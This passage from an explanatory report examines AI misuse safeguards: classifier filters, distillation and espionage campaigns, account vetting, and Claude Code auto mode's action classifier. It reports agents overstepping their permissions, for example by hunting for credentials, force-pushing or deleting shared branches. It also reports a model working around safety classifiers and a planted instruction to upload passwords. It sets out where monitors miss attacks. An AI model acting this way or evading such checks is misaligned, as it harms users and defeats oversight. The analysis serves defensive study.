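| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is the clearest result. Anthropic highlights a 40-fold reduction from the exchange classifier, the most compute-intensive design, to the final system. Compared with the older pair of classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic says the final system needs roughly 1% of the computing used to run Claude Opus 4.

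Most of the drop in refusals came from something other than the new architecture. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% of traffic with the system it described in 2025 to 0.05% with the final design. But when it ran these comparisons, its version of the older design already refused only 0.073% of traffic. The two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one.

The evidence that the final system is harder to break is even weaker, because the counts are small. The red-teamers found 14 high-risk vulnerabilities across the first and last designs. If the two were equally easy to break, the last design would have one or none of these by chance about 15% of the time, given how many attempts each received. The same calculation for the last two designs gives about 50%, so the results don't establish that adding the probe made the system more robust. However, the later red-teamers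 had better information and stronger incentives, which should have made their attacks more effective. The new system therefore seems at least roughly as strong as the old one, and probably stronger, while using a small fraction of the compute.

The definition of success excludes some harmful results. A method that extracted full answers to five of the eight questions would not count as high-risk. Neither would one that extracted slightly less than half the detail on all eight, although a patient attacker might find that useful. In the test on recorded attacks, the researchers also counted an alarm at any point as a successful defence, even if the model had already given part of the answer. They acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

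A reward programme can also miss attacks that more capable people would find. Participants had found no universal jailbreak against the version with a small and a large classifier, but outside experts found several, using automated tools and considerable effort. This is a strong reason not to assume that no universal jailbreak exists just because none has been found. Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the infrastructure around the classifiers could work as jailbreaks.

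### Limits that remain when the harm is text

Filters sometimes fail, and the provider then has to rely on whatever else limits the harm. The model's safety training is a separate defence from the classifiers, so the model may still refuse a prompt that gets past the filter. But attackers usually design jailbreaks to defeat that training, as the 86% success rate suggests. The training can also get worse from one model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

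A better limit is to let a less capable model answer. When a classifier detects a restricted biology request to Claude Fable 5, the system passes it to Claude Opus 5, which knows less about biology and so can help an attacker less. This also makes false alarms less disruptive, because a student whose harmless question triggers the classifier still gets an answer.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because the alternative was to delay the whole release by weeks or months. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz called the range of questions that triggered the switch to a weaker model "sometimes comically" broad. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution with advice from experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology requests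 then fell back to the weaker model about 85% less often. Most of the gain went to people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork.

Professional biologists gained much less, because Fable 5 still hands over questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Good and bad projects in these fields can involve the same work. To make a live vaccine, for instance, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. As a safety margin, Anthropic also blocks requests that are very probably harmless. It says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the 85% reduction let more attacks through.

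Anthropic offers those professionals a more permissive version but restricts who can use it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, have identical weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model does, but different filters. Fable has the stricter filters and is open to everyone. Only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can directly use Mythos, which has looser filters. Biologists apply through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program.

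Vetting is the closest measure here to an ordinary permission, because it depends on who is asking, and a cleverly worded prompt doesn't change that. But a dishonest employee of a vetted laboratory, or a thief who steals its password, would also face only the looser filters.

Anthropic judged that the shared model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It therefore kept Fable 5's biology safeguards for Fable 5.1. In cybersecurity, where the new model was stronger, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepted that the classifiers would keep blocking some harmless work. It also found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1, while doing a task for a user inside the company, worked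 around safety classifiers with no attacker involved.

The newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, follow the same plan. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards made it possible to offer Fable to all users, and it invites organisations in those fields to apply for Mythos. The blogger Mowshowitz quotes some biology results from the new system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Teams used Mythos 5.2 on a research exercise, and graders estimated that reproducing their work without it would have taken 15 working days. The corresponding estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. If these estimates are about right, switching an attacker to a model like Opus 5.5 would withhold much of the help, but far from all of it.

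Anthropic again decided that the model did not reach the higher danger threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but objects that the company hasn't made clear what result would have crossed it. This also matters for the filters, because how much protection a model needs depends on how dangerous its unfiltered answers would be.

### Bans and quick repairs

A provider can also close an attacker's account after an attack has succeeded. The attacker keeps the first answer, but a weapons project is likely to need more than one, and the ban may prevent the rest. The provider needs records to detect the attack. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic required Fable 5 users to let it keep their data for 30 days. Banned users can open new accounts, so providers also look for misuse across accounts, which is a separate problem from judging one exchange.

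Records of a successful jailbreak can also help repair the filter. In mid-2026, US export controls temporarily cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the health-industry site HLTH (2026), this followed an Amazon research report on ways to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic then worked with Amazon and the US authorities on the problem. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that the models were back by 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases".

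The figure covers a technique that Anthropic already knew about, so it is weak evidence about the next one. Still, fast repair limits the harm a jailbreak can do, because one that works for a week is less useful than one that works for a year, particularly to somebody with a long project. Because Anthropic runs the models on computers it controls, a new classifier applies to all users at once, including attackers.

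### Public weights and the Kimi K3.1 Pro experiment

Nearly all of these protections disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone with suitable computers can then run the model privately. Classifiers and the code that computes a probe's score are separate programs, so the new operator can leave them out. The developer has no account to close and can't force anyone to install a repair. The effects of safety training remain in the weights, but Forkast, writing about the Chinese model Kimi K3, notes that people can quickly remove such safeguards from an open model and then run it on machines with no internet connection. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, warns that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

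A developer can instead try to keep the dangerous ability out of the weights. Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 and promised to release openly by 4 November. The model started from Kimi K3 and received much more training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the extra training was making the model steadily better at hacking. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the later reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. It removed both for the public version and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

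Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts to measure their effect. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's normal protections switched on. The model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The version without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the public version on 81%.

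This is a modest reduction. The public model fails twice as often, on 19% of the tasks rather than 9.5%, but it still succeeds on about four in five, which is plenty for an attacker. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the older Kimi K3 succeeded on only 33.3%. The additional training therefore raised the score by 57.2 points without the cuts and by 47.7 with them, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained. Much of the skill needed for hacking is probably just programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

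Dangerous biology might be easier to separate from the rest of what a model learns, since programmers have little use for virology, but the Kimi experiment can't show whether it is. Removal may also not be permanent, because someone with enough data and computing power could train a public model on the missing material, although that takes more work than leaving out a filter.

Moonshot defends the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models. It doesn't want open models to advance AI's hacking ability, and says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been available for at least three months. It also reports a score of 85.7% for an open model from its rival DeepSeek, which would mean that attackers could already get something slightly better. Moonshot produced all of these figures on its own test, and Maier points out that outsiders can't check the crucial comparison with closed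 models. Moonshot's reasoning would also let every developer release a model slightly weaker than the best one already available, so open models would keep getting better at hacking even though each release looks cautious by itself.

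## Misuse spread over many requests and accounts

A classifier that judges one exchange at a time can miss misuse that is visible only across many exchanges. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, and two other Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities with millions of requests that could each pass for ordinary work. Three months earlier, Anthropic had described hackers who divided a spying campaign into tasks that each looked like routine security testing. Providers detect this kind of misuse by comparing many requests. They can also limit how much each customer uses the model and who can become a customer.

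### Copying Claude through fraudulent accounts

AI companies routinely train cheaper versions of their own models on the originals' answers, a method called distillation. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three companies distilled Claude without permission, in more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. They mainly wanted examples of reasoning, programming and tool use.

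Anthropic's example of the kind of prompt it saw tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. A bank or a student might send the same prompt. It became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses and other request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

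Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Bans had a limited effect because the companies used proxy services, which resell access through networks of false accounts and replace any that Anthropic closes. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. In response, Anthropic built tools to detect coordinated accounts and shared technical evidence with other AI companies and cloud providers. It also tightened checks on the educational, research and start-up accounts that fraudsters abused most.

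Finally, it began to make Claude's answers less useful for training. This is a limit on effect, since it reduces what a copier gains even if nobody notices the copying. For example, Claude now summarizes its reasoning instead of showing it in full, although DeepSeek and Moonshot found a way to recover the full version.

The copying has grown since then. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies, including the original three. Alibaba's was the largest, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. When Anthropic banned its first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

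Anthropic competes with these companies and uses the case to argue for chip export controls, so its claims about how much they gained deserve some caution. The counts are more reliable because they come from Anthropic's own logs, but they still depend on whether it linked each account to the right company.

### A spying campaign in small tasks

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of these organisations. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work.

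Claude's training should have made it refuse. But the hackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms testing defences, and their software gave Claude one small technical job at a time, each of which looked legitimate on its own. Only the hackers' software kept track of the whole operation, so a check on a single exchange would have lacked the context needed to recognise the attack.

The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second, which showed that software was sending them. (Anthropic first reported thousands of requests per second and corrected this the next day.) Many honest companies also run Claude automatically, so speed alone is weak evidence of misuse.

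Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards, it improved the classifiers it uses to flag hacking and began building systems to detect such attacks earlier. Anthropic doesn't say how long the group had been active before anyone noticed, but the response came too late to prevent some of the break-ins.

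Claude's mistakes gave the victims some protection. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its results. More capable models will probably make fewer of these mistakes.

### Logs and suspicious series of requests

Monitoring depends on a log of who sent each request, when, and what the model did. Someone has to connect the entries to detect an attack, and the log itself does not stop one. For agents, OWASP recommends recording every tool call, the person or program that authorised it, and an identifier that links the steps of a task. An investigator could then see, for example, that 40 harmless-looking jobs all concerned the same company's network.

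Software can also search for suspicious series of requests automatically. Someone looking for a jailbreak may send hundreds of slight variations on one prompt, while someone copying a model may send questions that cover a subject unusually evenly. OWASP advises comparing requests over a long period, because an attacker can hide the variations among unrelated questions. This detection only reveals an attack unless the software can also slow or block the account. It can also raise false alarms, because a researcher who tests a model systematically behaves much like an attacker.

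An account's history can turn weak evidence into strong evidence. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests. A user who sends 100 harmless requests would trigger 0.5 false alarms on average, and ten would almost never happen by chance. However, false alarms tend to cluster in particular accounts. A virologist's harmless questions may trigger the filter all day, so ten alarms justify a closer look but not an automatic ban.

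Some misuse is hard to recognize from the text alone. Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, showed those customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The requests were real questions from people who thought they were using Kimi, so they would lack the repetitive wording of the earlier campaigns. Another company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks. Its instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the payment scheme. In such cases, investigators have to rely more on evidence about the accounts, such as payments and internet addresses.

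### Rate limits when attackers have many accounts

A rate limit slows an attack that needs many attempts and gives the provider more time to notice it. A per-user limit works poorly against someone with thousands of accounts. The averages in this table are calculated from Anthropic's totals for three of the copying campaigns.

| Company | Requests | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
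|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

A limit of one request a minute allows 1,440 a day, so the average account in each campaign would have stayed well below it. Some accounts were surely busier, but the companies could have spread the work more evenly. An ordinary office worker might send more than six requests a day.

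OWASP therefore also suggests a limit on total use, which an attacker can't raise by opening more accounts. This suits a product with small and predictable traffic, such as a bank's internal fraud detector. A large public service would have to set the limit so high that a copying campaign might stay under it, and if the campaign reached the limit, honest customers would lose service too. Such a service would do better to link the suspicious accounts and then limit them as a group.

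Even a group limit won't stop a prompt injection that works on the first try, or an attacker who practises on a copy of the model.

### Identity checks, throttling and suspension

Access control can prevent an attack outright, since someone without access can't send a request. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only approved customers could use. But attackers can steal access. In one case, a criminal used a company's stolen API key (the secret code that lets software use a customer's account) to attack other organisations for about three weeks.

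Identity checks make false accounts more expensive and bans harder to evade. When Anthropic sees signs of resale or use from a country it doesn't serve, it can require the account holder to prove their identity, and it bans accounts that fail.

A provider might watch a slightly suspicious account more closely or throttle it. Throttling means processing the account's requests more slowly, which slows an attack but doesn't stop it. With better evidence, the provider can disable dangerous tools or suspend the account to prevent any further use of it.

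An attacker's apparent skill is a poor guide to how urgently to respond. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) argue in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that real attacks challenge the assumption that technical sophistication shows how much risk someone poses. AI now lets individuals run campaigns that once needed a skilled team.

Anthropic says it now tries to trace proxy accounts to an organisation and act against them together. Closing them one by one gives the network time to replace them, and probably also helps the attacker work out which behaviour exposed each account. Agents require a faster response because they can keep acting while staff investigate, and at several requests per second they can do a lot of damage in ten days. OWASP recommends being able to revoke an agent's credentials and isolate its session immediately.

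### How monitoring and filters help each other

Limiting attempts makes a filter harder to beat because an attacker has to search for an input that gets through. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different method for extracting its reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the company used the successful methods in a larger campaign. Under a limit of one request a minute per account, the test would have taken more than eight days with a single account but 40 minutes with 300. The limit protects the filter much better if the provider can tell that the accounts belong together.

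Detected attacks also help improve filters, as the Amazon report on Fable 5 did. Anthropic used the spying campaign to improve its hacking classifiers, and it strengthened its classifiers for copying when it launched Fable 5.

A blocked request can also lead to an investigation that uncovers wider misuse, which blocking alone would not stop. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a disease-causing virus spread by mosquitoes, more transmissible, and it was to take place at a military institute. That combination worried Anthropic, which investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

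The operator regained access within days of the ban. Its platform then began sending biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. In other cases, Claude helped with toxin research that could serve medicine or weapons, and the classifier let most of it through by design. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably judge a user's intentions in such fields, and that only trusted users should have access to the most advanced biology abilities.

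### Vetted access to hacking abilities in late 2026

Cybersecurity has the same difficulty, because defenders and attackers test whether a flaw is exploitable in much the same way. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore relax their filters for customers they have vetted.

OpenAI and Anthropic began with different access policies. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that only about 40 organisations were getting Claude Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was opening its tools to a wider group of verified users. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that the small programme gave defenders time to repair flaws before attackers had similar models. Anthropic has since opened applications much more widely, and its *Cyber Verification Program* now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.2.

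| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, developing attack tools | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of power grids or bank transfer systems | Up to 25 |

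An individual must show government identification and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand is currently delaying Red Team decisions. Red Team applicants must vouch for background checks and restrictions on outgoing network traffic, and provide evidence of their work. For Specialized Access, Anthropic works with the US government to review each organisation. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier.

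Some requirements protect against the theft of a vetted account. Defense Access customers must replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December they can't use long-lived keys at all. Weekly replacement would have cut short the three-week misuse of the stolen key, if the thief couldn't get the new one.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers above standard access. Individuals and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, but only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red. Blue reduces refusals on some models, including GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI reduces refusals on the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra only under Red. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, needs a further approval.

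Approval doesn't change anything by itself. An administrator has to enable the looser setting for particular users or projects, and in OpenAI's Codex app the user also has to switch it on. This applies least privilege to the filters, since an employee who needs them relaxed for one task can keep the standard ones for everything else. Customers may not resell this access or build it into products for outsiders. (Anthropic accepts applications for some outside services, including those whose staff use Claude and send customers only finished work.)

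Vetting reduces the number of possible attackers and makes misuse easier to trace. However, an approved employee's agent can still follow an instruction planted in a web page, and OWASP points out that such an agent passes every identity check.

### Privacy and the customers who lose access

A provider can find patterns across requests only if it keeps and examines them. The 30-day retention Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 in June 2026 applied even to business customers that had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says staff can't read conversations by default. A small group can review flagged ones, and the system records each access in a log that reviewers can't alter.

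These rules reduce the chance of abuse by staff, but a hospital or law firm may have promised its own clients that no outsider would keep their data. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes a reversal after pressure from business customers. The change is narrower than the headline suggests, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30-day retention as the default, with a temporary exemption for eligible customers. Anthropic plans to replace the exemption with a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls.

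*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system at OpenAI, Private Safety Processing. Software compares related requests while the text stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that the customer holds. OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a suspected problem. By late November, OpenAI required this system for GPT-6 Cyber projects that otherwise kept no data.

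This is a good compromise for an honest customer, who can investigate an alarm and share the relevant text to clear it up. A dishonest customer has no reason to share anything, so OpenAI would have to decide whether to ban them without reading the evidence. Linking accounts may also be harder when each customer's text is stored separately. These problems matter because the covert biology platform used a service with no data retention to hide its users' requests.

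Vetting also excludes people with good reasons for wanting access. An independent security tester can't get Anthropic's Red Team tier, however skilled they are. Anthropic may also refuse an organisation that it can't verify, that a government might force to hand over access, or that mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Each reason is sensible, but together they put defenders in some countries at a disadvantage.

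People without approval are subject to the standard filters. SecurityBrief US quotes a practitioner whose team found that Fable 5 often blocked routine defensive work and passed it to a weaker model. Even mentioning a CVE, the standard label for a publicly known software flaw, could trigger the switch to the weaker model.

Strict controls on one model may move some misuse to the least protected model that is good enough for the job. Zhipu, which Anthropic also accuses of copying, first tried to extract Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the safeguards interfered. Its staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which they thought had weaker protection.

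An attacker can also avoid all these controls by using an open-weight model. A company can add to the supply of such models by training its own model on Claude's answers and then publishing the weights. The protections around Claude don't carry over to the new model. Anthropic found in its own research that copying a strong model's general reasoning can also pass on dangerous biology or hacking skills, even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject.

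## Checks on what an agent reads and does: Claude Code's auto mode

Filters and account checks mostly protect other people from a model's users. A programming agent can also harm its own user by deleting files, leaking a password or breaking a server, even when nobody is attacking. Claude Code, the agent that hackers misused in the 2025 spying campaign, runs on the user's computer, where it can read and edit files and run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system.

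In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier allows or blocks Claude's riskier actions and a separate check screens what Claude reads. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscribers in August and later extended it to other plans.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked its user to approve most commands and file changes. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic attributes these high rates to approval fatigue, its term for the careless approval that OWASP also warns about.

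The approval rate is weak evidence by itself. If 99 commands in 100 are harmless, a careful user will approve about 99% of them. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they evidently read some of what they are shown. But people reject plans for many reasons besides danger.

By mid-2026, 62% of users had either bypassed Claude Code's permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Without auto mode, many of these users would realistically have no checks at all.

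### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would allow. In an example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. An agent can also misjudge what an action will affect, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. In a prompt injection, planted text redirects the agent. Finally, a misaligned model would pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said in March that it had not seen this in practice.

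Anthropic tuned the classifier for overeagerness and honest mistakes because Anthropic had real examples of both. But the classifier evaluates the action itself, so blocking a harmful action prevents the harm whatever led the agent to attempt it.

### One command from request to result

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in Git, the system that most programmers use to record versions of their code. Some branches exist only on the developer's computer and others on a server she shares with colleagues. Claude lists the branches and proposes a command that would delete several from the server. (Anthropic's log includes a real case much like this one.)

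Claude Code first checks each action against fixed rules. A deny rule blocks a matching action immediately. An allowlist lets through actions that change nothing, such as reading and searching files, and users can add their own allow rules. Auto mode suspends any allow rule broad enough to let almost any program run, such as one that approves every Python command, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.

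Claude Code also exempts most of Claude's edits to files in the project folder. This saves time, and the developer can review and undo the edits in Git. The deletion is a shell command that affects a server, so it isn't exempt.

The command therefore goes to the classifier, which was originally a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and is now Sonnet 5 by default. In the first stage, the model answers only yes or no to whether to block the action, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it answers no, the command runs. If it answers yes, it gets the same material again and reasons before deciding. This second stage takes relatively little computation, because only the last instruction is different and the computer can reuse most of its earlier work. Here, the classifier should block the command, since the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the developer may have meant only the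 branches on her own machine.

Claude receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. It might now list each branch with its latest description so that the developer can choose. That command is harmless and runs, but it returns text that other people wrote. Before Claude reads the text, an injection probe scans it for attempts to take over the agent. If the probe finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to distrust the text and go back to what the user asked for. The text is not removed, so a false alarm does little harm, but a persuasive injection can still work.

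After three consecutive blocks, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to decide. False alarms alone would rarely cause a pause. At the 0.4% false alarm rate that Anthropic measured, an agent would make about 5,000 harmless calls before it reached 20 blocks. With the fast filter alone, which has a false alarm rate of 8.5%, it would make about 235 harmless calls.

The limit mainly stops an agent that keeps trying variations on something the classifier refuses, but the agent still gets several tries. Anthropic measured a 17% miss rate on real cases. If each dangerous attempt independently had that chance of passing, at least one of three would pass 43% of the time. The true figure is likely lower, because similar attempts probably tend to fail together.

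An unattended run may have nobody to take over. Anthropic originally ended such runs when they reached the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude now keeps working, although the blocked action still doesn't run. The limit therefore no longer stops a persistent agent in an unattended run.

### What the classifier doesn't read

The classifier receives the user's messages, Claude's tool calls (except simple lookups), and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project. Claude Code removes everything else, including Claude's prose and the results of its tool calls.

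The classifier doesn't see Claude's prose, so Claude can't use it to argue for its own action. Otherwise, Claude might write that a branch is "definitely" its own or that the user has already agreed, and the classifier might accept the claim.

Removing the results keeps planted text away from the classifier. Suppose a file contains an instruction to upload the project's passwords to a website for "validation", and Claude follows it. The classifier receives the user's request and the upload to an unknown site, and can flag the upload as dangerous without the text that prompted it. An attacker therefore has to get text past the probe, mislead Claude, and get it to take an action that looks like something the user wanted.

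Anthropic also tested the classifier with different inputs. It did worse on overeager actions when it also read Claude's prose and the tool results, perhaps because Claude's framing influenced it. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The drawback of hiding tool results is that the classifier often can't tell what a command refers to. If Claude cancels job "abc123", the name of the job's owner may have appeared only in the result of an earlier lookup. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, measured this by asking nine models to judge recorded actions. Even when the request spelled out which jobs the agent could touch, the models approved 60% of the cancellations it didn't allow. When they could also read earlier tool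 results, they approved only 4%. None of those results contained injected text, so the experiment measured the drawback of hiding them but not the benefit.

Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the missing facts. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code runs a Git status check itself and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether code is about to go to a public or a private repository. Ordinary software gathers these facts, so a planted instruction is much less likely to distort them.

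Claude can delegate part of a job to another agent, called a subagent. Claude's instruction then takes the place of the user's message, so every delegated task would look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, and reviews the subagent's work before Claude reads its report. If the review finds a problem, Claude still gets the report, with a warning attached.

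### The March 2026 results

Anthropic published results for each stage on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Type of error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check runs only on actions the fast filter has flagged, so it can release an action but never add a block. This reduces false alarms but increases misses. On the staff's 10,000 calls, it cut wrongful blocks from about 850 to 40. It also let through about five more of the 52 overeager actions.

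The 17% miss rate comes from nine misses in 52 actions, too few for a precise estimate. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard calculation for small samples, runs from 9% to 30%. This range accounts for chance but not for how Anthropic collected the cases. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed.

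In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented. For example, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to shared code), and Claude tried to force-push, which overwrites the history stored on the server. The request was about the same work, but the user had not mentioned overwriting anything. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

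Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

### Permissions that nobody stated

Outside researchers have found much higher miss rates on requests that leave the user's permission unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests with a clear goal but an uncertain scope or risk. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's permission.

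Part of the reason was the exemption for project files. Of all the actions that changed something, 37% were edits that never reached the classifier. When the usual command for a job was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file directly. But even among the actions the classifier did judge, it missed 70% of those it should have blocked. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests.

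Yang and colleagues ran the same requests on a newer version in November. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 actions that went too far and blocked 19 of 52 legitimate ones. When they repeated the test on the same 24 actions, it approved between 10 and 16 of them, so the exact rate is uncertain. The checks in competing products, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, approved 93% and 80% of actions that went too far.

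In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key allows it to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 excessive actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. No checker can reliably enforce an unstated rule, so the miss rates partly measure how vague the requests were.

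When the researchers added a sentence to each request stating the permitted scope, Claude Code's miss rate on the recorded actions fell from 67% to 8%, and its false alarm rate fell from 42% to 2%. The added sentences also helped the agents themselves. When the researchers reran the complete tasks with them, none of the three agents proposed an action outside the stated scope. However, the researchers took the sentences from the answer key, and real users will often forget to state a restriction.

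Replacing Claude Sonnet 5 with Opus 5.5, a stronger classifier, didn't solve the problem. Misses fell to one in 24, but only because Opus 5.5 refused every request for a second-stage judgement, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

The classifier can also miss harm inside a program that a command starts. If Claude writes a script and runs it, the classifier can examine the script, because writing it was a tool call. But the classifier may not see a script that was already in the project. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command for removing temporary build files. The same command deletes the source code in a project where someone has changed the build instructions.

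Wu and colleagues' alternative, Caper, runs each command in an isolated container with no network access and records what changes. A model then compares the changes with the user's request. If the model rejects the changes, the software restores the container to its earlier state. In the researchers' tests of 102 tasks with harm hidden in the project's own tools, harm occurred in 63% of tasks with auto mode's usual check and in 7% when Caper replaced it.

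The comparison used tasks designed to contain the kind of harm that Caper detects, and both systems used the same OpenAI model as the judge. The result therefore favours observing what a command does over reading its text, but it doesn't measure the classifier that Anthropic ships. Caper could also miss code that delays its harm until after the observation ends.

### The evidence for making auto mode the default

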